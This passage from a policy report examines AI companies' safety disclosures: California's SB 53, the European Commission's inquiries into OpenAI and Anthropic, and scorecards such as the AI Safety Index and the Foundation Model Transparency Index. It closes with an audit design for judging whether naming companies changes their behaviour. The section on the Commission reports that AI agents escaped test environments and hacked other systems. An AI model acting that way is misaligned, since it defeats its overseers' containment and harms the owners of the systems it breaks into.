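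SB 53's whistleblower section would probably not protect an employee who had this kind of conversation, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. Employees' freedom to speak also matters to regulators. Bonta's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees that fast progress in AI could lead to a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

### The European Commission's inquiries

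By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

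The Commission has much stronger powers than California does under SB 53. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale, so it does not have to rely on what a company chooses to publish. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The deadlines in the EU code could matter if the Commission looks at when it was told about the incidents. If OpenAI's leaders knew of the wiki incident for weeks, as Reuters reported, they may have missed a deadline. But the code covers only sufficiently serious incidents, and OpenAI may have told the Commission long before it told the public.

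Some lawyers think the inquiries could fail for the more basic reason that the AI Act's research exemption may cover this sort of testing. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is not much help, because it covers models the company uses only internally "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. An agent that leaves its test environment would seem to be one of those cases, but OpenAI left that decision to itself.

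## Scorecards that compare companies' disclosures

Watchdogs and academics have asked the same questions about many companies and published the scores, to try to find out whether some behave worse than their rivals. A complaint about one late report doesn't show this. Four of these ratings cover companies involved in the disputes over safety documents, but none measures how many days late a report was.

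### Scoring the promises

The Midas Project graded the 16 original signatories of the Seoul commitments on 19 February 2025, nine days after their safety frameworks were due. The Midas Project (2025) said ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments, including Meta, Mistral and xAI (which had published only a draft). Six companies received an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The group found risk thresholds vague throughout, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. Its tracker received some official notice through a mention in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

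The tracker graded safety frameworks because the companies had promised them by that date. A company could score well and still release a model without a safety report.

Wang and colleagues' study is closer to the later disputes because it scored companies against the White House commitments, which do promise reports on models. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the 16 companies that had signed, using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

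OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. xAI does not appear because it never signed.

Seven of the questions are about public reporting, including whether a company reports its safety evaluations and its adversarial testing. OpenAI earned the points for both, but not the points for reporting a model's limitations and appropriate uses. A company earned a point if it had published suitable material by the end of the year, even if the report was late. OpenAI could therefore lead the table in the same month that it published o1 test results from the wrong version of the model.

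The researchers did not ask companies to defend themselves, but others did. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä wrote to the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review in 2024, and all but Inflection replied. She found less progress on public reporting than on technical work such as red teaming. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, also asked signatories for statements on their progress.

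### Grading companies as a whole

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, grades nine companies on much more than their documents. It uses 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven outside experts, who gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

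Anthropic came first with a C+. Google DeepMind received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table and a C+ in its text.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all received a C+ for risk assessment. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, while Google was slightly behind on the detail in its model cards. The reviewers criticised the lack of independent checks on companies' evaluations, and noted that Google and OpenAI had paid outside testers.

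The institute is a campaign group, and this affects what it rewards. Its ten indicators on information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and whose lawyer criticised both Google and OpenAI in February 2026. A company could reasonably dispute its grades for these reasons, though none of this makes the grades wrong.

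Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external testing relates to its internal use of models, disclosing that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". Critics had been asking companies for such details about timing since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored disclosure itself, on 100 indicators. They asked about the data and computing power behind a model, its risks, and how people use it. Across 13 companies, the average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. (Klyman, who also worked on the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.)

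Only a few of the 100 indicators concern the subjects of the disputes. One covers whether a company tested a model's risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Another covers whether it disclosed which outside groups had tested the model before release, and others cover risk thresholds and change logs. Many more points depend on matters such as water use, licensed data and the number of users. IBM's score therefore doesn't mean that it tests for dangerous abilities more thoroughly than Google does.

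A company's score also depends on which model is assessed. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models scored, including Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4. The researchers scored xAI on Grok 3, so the company's 14 points don't reflect the card it published for Grok 4.

Companies responded to this index more directly than to the others, at least for a while. In 2024 the researchers sent them detailed private requests to submit their own transparency reports. This evidently prompted disclosure, as the companies that submitted reports published new information on 16.6 indicators on average. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that only 30% of the companies contacted for the 2025 edition agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Anthropic was among those that stopped submitting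 reports.

### Whether criticised companies improved more

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all drew complaints about their safety documents in 2025. If public criticism had a large effect on disclosure in general, their scores might have improved more than other companies' scores.

| Company | Criticised in the 2025 disputes | Transparency index, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, late 2025 to mid-2026 |
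|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Down 14 points | C+ to C |
| Google | Yes | Down 6 | C to C |
| Meta | Yes | Down 29 | D to D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Not scored in 2024 | D to F |
| Anthropic | No | Down 5 | C+ to C+ |
| Amazon | No | Down 2 | Not graded |
| Mistral | No | Down 37 | First graded in 2026 (F) |
| Alibaba | No | Not scored in 2024 | D- to D- |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | D to D- |
| DeepSeek | No | Not scored in 2024 | D to F |

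Meta was the only criticised company to improve on either measure, and it had one of the largest falls on the other. IBM and Writer, a business software company, gained the most on the transparency index, and neither was involved in the disputes.

This is weak evidence that criticism failed, because the index's methods changed between editions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the 2023 edition, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. But the researchers had changed how they gathered evidence, and much of the rise came from information that companies supplied in their new reports. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators, raised the standard for several of them, and merged separate sets of questions about intentional harms, unintentional harms and limitations into one group on risk. As a result, readers cannot track Google or OpenAI on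 the same safety-testing question through all three editions. Anthropic's small fall is also harder to interpret because the company had stopped writing its own report, and companies that write their own tend to score considerably higher.

The AI Safety Index changed less. The institute kept 35 indicators and added two, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer joined the panel. But the reviewers grade whole areas, so the results don't show how a company's score on a single indicator changed. xAI's overall grade fell while it was publishing model cards more regularly than before. It also received an F for current harms, where a reviewer cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children. OpenAI's apparent decline may only be due to rounding, since its score is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.

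The dates are a bigger problem because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence collected up to 8 November 2025, months after the complaints about GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The first of the two grades therefore already reflected any quick improvements, such as Google's longer model card. The next edition could reflect only later changes, including the Gemini 3 Pro card, which Google published on time ten days after the cutoff.

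Meta's improvement also has other possible causes. Reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework, but the institute noted that several companies had updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Laws can also lower scores if they lead companies to send regulators information they might otherwise have published. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information privately and that recent laws focus on disclosure "behind closed doors".

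### Why Chinese companies are a poor comparison group

To measure the effect of criticism, researchers need to know what companies would have done without it. Chinese developers might seem to show this, because Western journalists have given much less attention to their model cards.

In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had released since 2021. It could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had a result published by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models, though the companies may have tested some of them privately. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings, which Reuters first reported.

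These figures suggest that publishing safety results is rare in China, but they don't show that press scrutiny explains the difference. The nine companies released an average of 95 models each, so most of the models cannot have been flagships. The Western disputes were mainly about flagships, and many small or specialised models from Google and OpenAI probably lack their own safety results too. Combining more than five years of releases also hides any trend. A useful comparison would show whether Chinese disclosure changed between 2024 and 2026, while Western companies were under pressure.

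Chinese companies also work under different rules. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge these companies by American and European expectations about public documentation. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, describes an official programme in which companies register their models with a Chinese research institute, which tests them, issues certificates and publicises the results. A company that takes part might see less need to publish its own model card.

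Western pressure also reached Chinese developers. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax, one of the nine, had joined the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a researcher at a Chinese laboratory said the team took some of its cues on safety from organisations such as METR. The Western indexes already grade Alibaba and DeepSeek. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern, so its companies may change for their own reasons.

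### An audit with named and unnamed companies

An older study of face-analysis software has a better design. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers published the results in early 2018 and named the companies.

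In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies in August 2018, using the same photographs of members of parliament. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
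| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. If the named companies had improved only because technology got better across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should have benefited too. The comparison is good evidence that naming companies made a difference, and stronger evidence than the named companies' improvement alone.

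The evidence is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have started from a worse position and improved just as fast. There were only two unnamed companies, and the researchers had not chosen them at random, so the gap could also reflect how much each company was investing in the technology. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed, so they could concentrate on passing it.

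### What a test of safety documents would need

A similar study of safety documents would need scores from before the criticism for both groups of companies. The face-analysis study lacked these for its unnamed companies. Wang and colleagues have published some of these scores, with the reason for each. Their evidence ends in December 2024, before the disputes over Deep Research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Someone could answer the same 30 questions about the same companies using evidence from the end of 2025, just before SB 53 took effect.

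Those questions alone are too coarse, though. OpenAI already had the points for reporting safety evaluations and adversarial tests, so its score could not have improved on either. For every major release, researchers would have to record when the public got access, when the first dangerous-capability results appeared, which version the company had tested, and whether it named the outside testers. They would need archived copies, because companies sometimes revise a card without changing its date, as xAI did when it removed UK AISI's findings. Scorers should also not know which companies critics had named, as far as possible with such well-known products.

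Finding companies for the unnamed group would be harder, because few build similar models under the same laws. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it sells itself partly on safety and might have published its reports on time anyway. Its staff also see the press criticism of Google. If an unnamed company improves its documents to avoid being the next target, the comparison will make naming look less effective than it was.

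A watchdog could deal with some of these problems by listing the gaps in each company's documents, publicising a random half of them, and checking six months later whether the company had filled those gaps more often than the others. New laws and the company's own publication schedule would affect both halves alike. Randomising the gaps might work better than scoring every company privately and choosing at random which to name first, because with only about ten companies, chance could easily decide the result. A company might respond by fixing every gap, which would hide the effect. The watchdog would also have to publish any serious gap at once, such as missing results on biological weapons, and randomise only the lesser ones.
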